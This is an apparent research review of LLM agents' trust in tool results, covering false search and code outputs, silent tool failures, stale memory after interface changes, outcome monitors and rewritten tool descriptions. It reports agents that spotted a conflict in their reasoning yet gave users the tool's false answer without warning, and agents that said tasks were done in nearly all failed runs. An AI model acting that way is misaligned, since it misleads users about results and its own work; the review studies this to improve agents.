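The override rate is better evidence than the adoption rate that agents rely on tools too much, because in an override the model could have given the right answer and didn't. A high adoption rate doesn't prove overreliance, since an agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept the one it finds. These models knew only about half of the answers to the search questions.

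Still, an override can be a reasonable choice. A code executor normally deserves more trust than a model that gets 85% of sums right. In the search test, the results contained the false answer but not the true one, so an agent that checked a second source found the same false answer. Real search results are usually more mixed. Some overrides also replace lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions about long documents, the override rate reached 91.9%, but the models scored only 40% without the sub-agent's report, and random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

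Agents had less excuse for adopting the less plausible errors. When the search results contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. When the code executor's numbers were off by a factor of between 2 and 101, they adopted them 24.5% of the time. Agents did pay some attention to plausibility. For the smaller numerical errors, they adopted 56.3% of results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

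Outdated knowledge doesn't explain the overrides either. The override rate for search was still 54% on facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

Yang and colleagues ran a smaller, 90-question search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which they describe as frontier models. All four adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. These rates are rough because there were so few questions (Sonnet's interval runs from 13.6% to 54.5%). Newer models have since overtaken all four.

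It is unclear whether more capable models resist better. In the main experiment, larger models generally adopted less, but not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found the opposite among small Qwen2.5 models that could consult a neural network's predictions. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Agreeing with a good predictor is often sensible, so the larger model's judgment wasn't necessarily worse.

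The harm from misplaced trust can outweigh the benefit of having the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received tool results with the same agents given no evidence. Reliable results helped, but persistently misleading ones left the agents worse off than no evidence did.

### Right in the reasoning, wrong in the reply

Agents sometimes work out the right answer and then report the tool's wrong one. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in arithmetic runs where the final answer was the tool's false number. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. The smaller model warned the user in none of 355 such runs, and the larger one in 12 of 173.

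These figures overstate how often the models gave an answer they had identified as wrong. The "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, and a model can mention a value without treating it as correct. A model with low confidence in its own long multiplication may reasonably accept the executor's result, but it could still tell the user that the two results differ. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the replies containing a false result included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave most of these warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%.

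Most of the models also made more tool calls when the executor's results were false, which suggests that they were checking. Running the same code again didn't help. The experiment applied the same factor to every output for a given problem, so a repeat gave the same wrong result and appeared to confirm it. Running a calculation with a known answer, such as 1 + 1, would have exposed the error.

Six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when a tool returned it, but only 1.8% of the time when the user's message stated it. The instructions in the tool version told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of this difference. Whether search results came from a tool or from the user made little difference.

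As with whether a tool was needed, the models' hidden states contained information that their actions didn't reflect. Probes on three of the models distinguished true from false executor results almost perfectly, even in runs where the model accepted both.

### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. They told the model to compare the result with what it already knew ("compare"), to make one check of a different kind if the two conflicted ("verify"), or to report any conflict to the user ("disclose"). The table gives averages over six models.

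| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code | Accuracy with true results, search | Accuracy with true results, sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

"Verify" is the best compromise, since it lowered the average adoption of false results without making the models doubt true ones. However, its effect varied widely. "Verify" roughly halved GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false executor results, from 60.4% to 31.3%, but had no effect on its adoption of false search results. Further searches in the search test also returned the false answer, so checking was less likely to help there.

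Reliability labels had a smaller effect. When every search result was labeled "low reliability" and the prompt told the models to consider the label, they adopted the false answer 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for "high reliability" and 75.4% for no label. Without that instruction, the labels made no clear difference. All the results in a search had the same label, so the agent had no better-rated source to use instead. Labels might have a larger effect when sources disagree.

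Sceptical instructions have also had only partial success with images. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, showed a vision-language model pictures of objects along with a fake detector's report that the object wasn't there. The model gave a probability of 0.14 to seeing the object, compared with 0.99 when the report was true. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised that probability only to 0.46.

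Training has helped little so far. Yang and colleagues tried several standard methods on open models, and the best result that held across three models was a drop in adoption of 1 to 5 percentage points.

### Noticed and unnoticed faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) measured how often agents notice a fault midway through a longer task. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel agency. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways. The call timed out, the tool had disappeared, the tool rejected a parameter as if somebody had renamed it, or the tool returned a wrong value in the normal format. The six models, none of them frontier models, were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, plus one reasoning and one non-reasoning model each from DeepSeek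 and Qwen.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If agents would have flagged wrong values at that last rate without noticing the error, they noticed only about 44% of them.

Agents noticed the three kinds of explicit error at almost the same rate, 91% to 92%, although the errors require different responses. This suggests that agents mainly react to the error message. To spot a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list. Kraishan could measure only what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

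The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to conclude that reasoning makes agents less observant, and the gap was clearest in Qwen.

Kraishan also tested an instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected. It made no difference for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The "verify" instruction that Yang and colleagues tested worked better, perhaps because it named a specific action. Their tasks were also shorter and gave the agent less to keep track of.

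The wrong values rarely changed what the agents did to the simulated environment. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a normal run, close to the 63.3% rate at which two normal runs of the same task matched. But an agent can leave the environment in the right state and still tell the user something false. Results were less encouraging on ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes alternative routes around a broken tool. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery rates there were 37.15% lower for faults without an error message than for explicit errors.

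Such faults also occur in real tools. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 in 15 scientific tools, most often missing data. They warn that a database might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. Their agent, which ran on a small Gemini model, usually told the user about explicit errors but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. They searched each tool for faults, so the 91 cases don't show how often ordinary calls go wrong.

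### Judging a source useless and querying it anyway

Noticing a bad result helps only if the agent then does something different. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-step factual questions and a search tool that sometimes failed by returning an unrelated paragraph. Each agent had eight actions. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't influence the original agent.

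The agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

One useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, since a better query might work. The original prompt also didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so some persistence was reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore added this information, and the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then answered mostly on their last action. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth. They were following the deadline rather than their own judgments of the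 results. Even when shown a running count of useless results, they didn't use it to decide when to stop.

A rule in the harness worked. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every option except answering. This raised Haiku's average success from 50.1% to 59.8% across six patterns of failure and recovery, including one in which the source never failed. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested, already decided when to stop based partly on the evidence. The rule raised its success with a permanently failing source from 40% to 51%, but its average gain across the six patterns wasn't statistically significant.

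For some of the smaller models, a deadline worked about as well as the rule but required more searches. The rule also needs tuning, because the failing sources in the main tests either recovered after at most three bad results or never recovered. If a source takes longer to recover, an agent could give up just before it does.

### Outcome monitors

A harness can also check results itself. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a program that learns what normal results look like and comments on abnormal ones:

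1. It studies records of successful runs and looks for properties that always hold, for example that a price is positive or that a result repeats the customer number in the request.
2. It compares each new result with these properties.
3. If one doesn't hold, it passes on the result with a note that names the property and lists tools the agent could use to recover.
4. The agent decides what to do. It can use a listed tool, try again or ignore the note.

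On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with faults that produced no error, two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models completed 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it. MiniMax M3 rose from 5 completed tasks to 20. The monitor still helped when the DeepSeek models could reason at length.

The list of recovery tools accounted for the gain. In a separate comparison with the DeepSeek models, a note without the list did no better than no monitor, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. As with the empty people searches, knowing that a result was suspect wasn't enough for the agent to correct it. Naming the violated property made no detectable difference compared with a general warning, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

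ToolMaze suits this remedy well because it specifies substitutes for its tools. Many real tools have no substitute, or none that is listed. The monitor also missed many faults of kinds it hadn't learned. It caught about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents, and only 6 of 27 where the error was inside plausible text. It did not improve completion there, since agents finished about two-thirds of those tasks despite the faults.

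False alarms can do harm even when the agent is free to ignore them. On 114 tasks without faults, agents completed 74 with the monitor and 74 without it, but they completed five tasks only with the monitor and five others only without it. Whether a monitor is worth having therefore depends on how often the tools go wrong.

### Distrusting sound tools

An agent can also err by rejecting a correct result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems by mixing reasoning with code. In one case, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept the 18 it had reached by reasoning. The study tested four models on four sets of problems, and cases like this made up at least 15% of each model's wrong answers on each set.

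This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that models accept false executor results. Xu and colleagues reported a share of wrong answers, not of all disagreements. Their models also had good reason for some doubt, because the executor runs code correctly, but the model may have written the wrong program.

Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

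Here pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i of the code. If C is above a threshold, the harness prompts the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider its reasoning and code in light of the result. Across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The confidence score is a rough estimate of r for each call, which is more useful than a fixed level of trust in the tool.

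The right amount of trust also depends on the kind of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) found that web search made agents badly overconfident in their answers, while running code could bring their confidence closer to their real accuracy. An agent that distrusted both equally would lose some of the benefit of running code.

An agent that avoids tools altogether also misses corrections. Liu and colleagues recorded a vision-language model's preferred answer before and after 15,782 calls to tools such as text readers and object detectors. The call corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time and spoiled a right one 9.9% of the time, so refusing every call would have lost slightly more right answers than it saved.

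Checking can also cost more than it saves. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and can rely on the partner, test it or help it. The best action a, given the history h, is the one with the lowest expected cost:

Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o)

The first term is the immediate cost. The second is the cost of the remaining decisions, V, averaged over the feedback o that the action might produce. As with checking a dataset before deleting it, a test is worth running only if it saves more than it costs.

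GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages of 314 scenarios. The other six models often bought tests that weren't worth the money. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to test, but Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of the needless tests couldn't have reduced the expected loss at all, because no result could have changed the best decision.

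The scenarios stated the partner's reliability and every cost, so a model only had to use this information, not find it. They also listed testing as an option, whereas an agent that receives a false search result has to think of checking it without being prompted. That difference may be why models check too much in the scenarios and too little when they search.

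## When tools change after an agent has learned them

An agent that has called a tool successfully has good reason to call it the same way next time, until a developer changes the tool. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Many of the modifications only reworded a description, but even a small difference can mislead an agent. The to-do service Todoist gives each task a priority from 1 to 4. In some places in its API reference and in two MCP servers for it, 1 is the highest priority, and in others 4 is. An agent that learned one convention and then used a tool that follows the other would mark its user's most urgent tasks as the least urgent.

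### An event without guests

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, which is also the source of the Todoist example, tested what agents do after such a change. In one of their runs, the agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the tool created calendar events:

1. The user asked for an event with Frank and Paul. The agent put their addresses in a field called `attendees`, and the service stored the event correctly.
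2. The service renamed the field to `guests`, and the harness gave the agent the new schema.
3. The user asked for an event called "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent wrote `attendees` again.
4. The service ignored the unknown field, replied that it had accepted the call, and stored an event with no participants.
5. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

When the same model hadn't done the first task, it used `guests` and succeeded. Real services can also ignore an undeclared parameter without returning an error. Four of the five commercial endpoints that Li and colleagues tested for this in the SilentProbe study did so.

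Xu and colleagues compared agents with no experience, valid experience, or outdated experience on the same final tasks. Valid experience came from an earlier task on the current version of the tool, and outdated experience came from an earlier task on the other version. They tested each change in both directions, so neither version was always the new one. The agents did the earlier tasks themselves, and the researchers kept only successful attempts.

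| Change | One version | Other version | Does the schema show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | `attendees` | `guests` | Yes |
| Structure | End time | Duration in minutes | Yes |
| Accepted values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | Yes |
| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekdays | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Months | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

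The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026. They could always search the tool's current documentation. In some tests the documentation was complete, and in others it gave the range of a number, such as 1 to 4, but not what the number meant.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
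|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, fields or values listed only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, current fields or values also in the schema | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete documentation, a number with a new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, the novices had to guess. They were right every time when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. The agents with outdated experience started with the old meaning every time. That was reasonable, because the user had stated the meaning in the earlier task and nothing in the schema or documentation contradicted it. The results with complete documentation are better evidence of a mistake, especially the 49%, where the correct field or value was already in the agent's prompt.

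These figures don't mean that agents should forget what they have learned. Let v, o and n be the success rates with valid, outdated and no experience, and let c be the chance that the tool has changed since the agent last used it. An agent that relies on its experience succeeds more often than a novice if

c < (v − n) / (v − o)

With incomplete documentation, the right-hand side is 0.37/0.77, or about 48%, so experience helps as long as the chance that the tool has changed is below that. When the schema shows the current fields, novices succeed every time, so experience can't help, and relying on it is worse if there is any chance the tool has changed.

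### Copying the last call

Novice agents searched the documentation before their first write in every run where it was the only source for the fields or values, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. At most 6% of experienced agents did so. An agent can't tell from its experience alone whether that experience is still valid, and agents referred to the earlier task about equally often whether their experience was valid or outdated. Some ignored clear evidence of a change. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the schema no longer listed `duration_minutes` but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

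Agents with outdated experience reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation, so users would rarely have heard about the failures.

Success rates differed widely between models. With complete documentation and a full schema, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in every run with outdated experience, while MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5%. Qwen copied the old call about as often as the others, but it then looked up the stored event or task and corrected it. Across all six models, 94 of the 97 runs that copied the old call and then read back the stored state succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that copied it and didn't read back. Without Qwen, average success with incomplete documentation would have been about 9% instead of 23%.

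Repetition made the problem worse. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten.

### Notes, retrieved memories and scripts

In those tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Agents also save what they have learned in files that outlast a conversation, so Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of storage. To make the memory necessary, they had the final request refer to something from the earlier one, such as "my review panel". Agents with no memory succeeded in only 3% to 10% of these tasks.

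| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Outdated | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| A memory file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| The three most relevant entries from that file | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| A skill: a script the agent wrote, plus a note | 91% | 61% | 30 |

Here, outdated memory was still far better than none. The agents nearly always remembered the right people or the right task, but got the form of the call wrong. By the formula above, they should use such a memory even if the tool has certainly changed, and also check the interface.

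Notes did less damage than a full conversation, possibly because they are less exact. Only 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, so the rest gave agents nothing outdated to copy. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation. Xu and colleagues didn't test which of these two differences mattered more. A skill keeps the old call in working code, and agents with an outdated skill used the old form in 71% of first writes, compared with 37% for agents with a memory file.

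### Warnings, documentation and reading back

Telling the agent that the tool had changed barely helped. The next table shows success when agents had outdated experience and complete documentation, along with the average number of calls to the language model. With valid experience, agents needed 2.9 calls.

| What the researchers added | Success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
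| A version number and an update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| The documentation, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| The documentation, in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 |
| The documentation, in the user's request | 99% | 2.9 |
| An instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The stored object, in the reply to every write | 79% | 4.6 |
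| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

An instruction to read the documentation could be nearly useless or almost perfectly effective, depending on where it was placed. In the system prompt, it lowered success. Agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% in the final task, so they had read the old documentation, which probably made the old call look even better supported.

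Putting the documentation in the request seems to be the best choice if the documentation contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, an instruction in the request to read it made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. The instruction to read back the result raised success to 69%, but agents made 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience.

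Reading back works because it compares the outcome with the request and doesn't rely on descriptions of the tool. But the agent still makes the wrong call first. It can correct a calendar event, but it can't unsend an email to the wrong people. Agents also don't always correct errors that the stored object shows. When every write returned that object, 77 runs still failed, and in 59 of them the object showed the error but the agent didn't write again.

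An easier remedy may be to change what the agent remembers. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent made the call, read back the result and confirmed it. Agents copied the check, and success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%. When the written history left out the check, success was 58%. The researchers ran this comparison to show that studies with invented histories can miss the problem. The result also suggests that a stored example should include a check as well as a call, although nobody seems to have tested that in a real memory system.

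These services were all small and synthetic, with one silent change at a time. Real updates often break several things at once, and some of those breaks produce errors, which give the agent a reason to doubt its memory.

### Changes that the agent can notice

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that agents can detect from the tools' responses. Its simulated computer system has 28 tools for jobs such as listing folders and testing network connections. The researchers replaced the tools' names with codes like `fn_x9` and hid their parameters, so an agent had to work out what each tool did by calling it. Each episode had five tasks in a row. Between tasks, seven of the codes were swapped among their tools, so a code that had read files might now list users.

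On average, models solved all five tasks in 93% of episodes in a control test with readable names and no changes. Hiding the names lowered this to 32%, and adding the swaps lowered it to 23%. The average was 3% in a test that combined the swaps with random timeouts and a limit of ten actions for finishing some tasks. Changing tools therefore account for only part of the drop from 93% to 3%.

The average also covers 15 very different models, most of which almost never completed an episode once the names were gone. With the swaps alone, Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 18 each. In the combined test, Sonnet completed none and the two Gemini models completed 4 and 5. Strong models could evidently relearn the tools if they had enough time.

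They relearned them inefficiently. Suppose the agent calls the code that used to read files and gets a list of users instead. Its notes show which code used to list users, so it should try that one next. If that code now tests a connection, it should try the old code for testing connections, and so on. The seven codes move in a single ring, so this finds the file reader after at most six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and the expected cost is

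(1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls

Here C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools out of n, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the four has moved. Toh and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 actions beyond the minimum on each later task, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. Some of these were ordinary exploration, since both models also exceeded the minimum when nothing changed. Subtracting those leaves about 19 extra actions for Gemini and 21 for Claude, more than four times the expected number. Gemini tried the next code in the chain no more often than chance. However, this is a demanding test of reasoning, and real updates rarely rotate tools in a ring, so the results are weak evidence of how agents handle a renamed field.

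An agent can get stuck even when a change is visible if the tool's response looks plausible. In one episode, Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling a code that had searched files before the swap but now returned empty results. It assumed it had the wrong file name and tried variations, much like the agents that searched for security staff under one synonym after another.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, changed which tools worked but kept their names and descriptions the same. The design resembles a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handled up to 90 scheduling requests in one conversation, using three groups of equivalent tools. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure. After turn 40, the working group stayed the same in some runs, changed back to an earlier one in others,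 and changed to one that had never worked before in others. The table gives the share of requests completed over the next 25 turns.

| Language model | No change | Back to an earlier group | To a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

All four models did worst after a switch to the new group, which they had no reason to try based on their experience. GPT-5.5, a frontier model when Ye ran the test, did best because it kept calling several groups on each request. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly and completed 99% of requests after a switch to a new group, though in only six runs. Calling several groups wastes calls but protects against silent changes. It would be dangerous with tools that send messages or make payments.

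The other models often settled into a routine and kept to it despite explicit failures. In one DeepSeek run, the agent called two tools from a group that had stopped working 25 turns earlier, noted that everything had failed, and drafted the email anyway with times from another tool. Replacing the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable made little difference in a few trial runs of DeepSeek and GPT-5.5.

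An explicit rule helped the two stronger models. Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as one failed. Ye's score takes the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplies these shares together, so calls to other groups lower it even when the agent completes the request. With the rule, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the scores of MiMo and Gemini Flash-Lite barely changed.

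### New versions without old habits

MCPEvol-Bench instead tests agents that have never used the old version of the tools. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 update the code of 123 real MCP servers in up to five rounds, choosing from 11 kinds of change modelled on real updates. The agents always saw the current descriptions. Another language model scored how fully they completed each of 201 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10.

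After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less, falling from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions hurt performance the most, while removing tools or parameters hardly hurt it. In one case, an update added two optional price limits to a train-ticket search. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains.

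Stale memory can't explain this drop, since the agents had no memory of the old tools. The updated servers may have been harder to use, with more tools and longer descriptions. The choice of tasks probably contributed too, because the researchers wrote them for the original servers and kept those that looked solvable there. A check on 50 servers supports this, since GPT-5.4 also scored lower with real older versions (6.63) than with the current ones (7.56).

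A tool's description can also contain outdated information. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies descriptions whose examples still mention old field names, along with renamed fields and distracting extra tools. It reports that software that repairs calls before they run raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 58.0% to 80.5% on one benchmark and from 71.7% to 81.3% on another.

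### Why memory helps in one test and hurts in another

| Test | What changes | Sign of the change | What memory did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience Rot | One detail that the task depends on | None in the reply, sometimes one in the schema | Outdated experience lowered success below a novice's |
| ScrambleToolBench | The codes of 7 of 28 tools | A different or faulty response | Editable notes raised completion by 14 points with swaps alone |
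| Set-shifting test | Which group of tools works | An explicit failure | No separate memory, only the conversation |
| MCPEvol-Bench | Tools, parameters and descriptions | The current descriptions | Stored workflows raised GPT-5.4's score from 6.24 to 6.71 |

Much of the difference comes from how much of the agent's memory is still true. In ScrambleToolBench, three-quarters of the codes stay the same at each swap, and an agent without notes may have to rediscover them all. In Experience Rot, the one detail that changed was always the one the agent needed. The novices there could also simply read the documentation, which ScrambleToolBench doesn't provide.

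The agents in ScrambleToolBench could also correct their notes at every step, and the responses indicated when a correction was needed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a new swap, it decided to clear its list of codes but keep its information about the task. Memory didn't always make agents more flexible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated codes slightly more often with notes than without them (2.76 times per task instead of 2.38), but it completed 60% of episodes instead of 35%. The 14-point average gain amounts to 11 more completed episodes out of 80, so its exact size is uncertain.

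The gain in MCPEvol-Bench is harder to interpret. The memory there stores sequences of steps, which can stay useful after a parameter changes, but Liu and colleagues don't specify which version of the servers the sequences came from. Two other additions helped nearly as much. Reflecting on mistakes raised the agent's score to 6.60, and planning first raised it to 6.52. The researchers reported these additions only for the updated servers, so they may make GPT-5.4 better at tasks in general without helping it cope with change.

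### Finding what has gone stale

Memory systems rarely track whether their contents are still true. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that invalid tool records accumulate as interfaces change, and describes version tracking as essential but rarely implemented. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), finds that few systems explicitly retire old procedures.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that finds outdated skills before an agent uses them. A language model first lists what a skill assumes about the outside world, such as a package version or a web address. It then separates the assumptions the skill depends on from passing mentions, because a version number in a comment can go out of date without harm. SkillGuard checks only the assumptions the skill depends on, using known changes or live sources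 such as package registries.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on 599 test cases where nothing relevant had changed, while checks that skipped the sorting step raised them 40% of the time. It found 76% of known changes with the best language model tested. When it checked 49 real skills against live sources, at least 86% of its alarms were correct.

SkillGuard also helps with repairs. A language model fixed 78% of outdated skills in one round when given details from SkillGuard of what had changed, and 10% when told only that the skill was outdated. The test accounts for part of that gap, because a repair passed only if it contained the new value, which SkillGuard supplied when it was available. SkillGuard needs a public source to check against, such as a package registry that lists new versions. If a private service reverses the meaning of its priority numbers without documenting the change,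 the agent has to read back what it wrote to find out.

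## Ways to give agents a more accurate model of their tools

An agent can be wrong about a tool because the tool's description is poor or because the agent doesn't act on a good one. Researchers have tried at least three ways to fix this automatically.

| Approach | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewriting | A tool's name, schema and original description | A small language model rewrites the description | New text for the agent to read |
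| Contract inference | The same, plus documentation and records of past calls | A language model lists what the tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is | A contract that the harness uses to choose which tools to show |
| Training on effects | Simulated tools with declared effects, and example runs that respect them | The agent's own language model trains on the examples | An agent with different habits |

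### Learning to rewrite descriptions

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a detail missing from a tool's description. The tool looks up the year a scientific work was published. When a user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the agent enters that phrase as the title and the lookup fails. If the description asks for the full title, the agent enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets the year.

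Other methods discover such details by running an agent on each new tool and revising the description after its failures. That is slow, and it's a bad idea if the tool makes payments. Guo and colleagues went through this process once, for 991 tools from ToolBench, and used the results to train a rewriter that doesn't need to call the tool:

1. A language model wrote 2,189 requests, most of them needing about three tools in sequence.
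2. A language model rewrote each tool's description according to general guidelines.
3. An agent attempted the requests. The researchers compared its failures with the correct calls, turned the differences into rules (such as which formats a parameter accepts) and added the relevant rules to each description.
4. They trained Qwen3-4B to produce these finished descriptions. In the first stage, 90% of the training examples included a summary of the agent's runs. In the second, only 10% did, so the rewriter had to manage with the schema and the original description.

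The training signal is therefore a set of model descriptions to imitate. The rewriter gets no reward for helping an agent succeed.

Guo and colleagues tested the rewriter on tools it had never seen, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. One of the three tests was StableToolBench, a more reproducible version of ToolBench, and the other two used the interfaces of Spotify and the film database TMDB. The table gives the share of requests in which every step succeeded.

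| Test | Original descriptions | General guidelines only | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| TMDB | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

The general guidelines account for much of the improvement everywhere except TMDB, and on one-step requests they did slightly better than the rewriter. The summaries of the agent's runs also mattered less than one would expect from the method's design. A rewriter trained on the same finished descriptions but without the summaries scored 44.1% on the multi-step requests, almost the same as the full version. On TMDB it scored only 57.7%, so the summaries may help more with unfamiliar kinds of tools.

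These tests also kept one mistake from spoiling the next step, because the evaluation made the correct call after each step, whatever the agent had chosen. In a separate test, the researchers removed this help and added as many as 150 irrelevant or loosely related tools to the list. The rewritten descriptions raised the success rate in that test by an average of 61% relative to the originals. Clear limits on what a tool is for evidently matter more when there are many tools to rule out. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the agent usually chooses among one to three tools, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

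Better descriptions also improved results on new tools more than training the agent did. Qwen3-4B's success rate on TMDB and Spotify averaged 54.1%. Training it on the ToolBench tasks raised this to 55.0%, better descriptions alone raised it to 62.1%, and both together to 62.9%.

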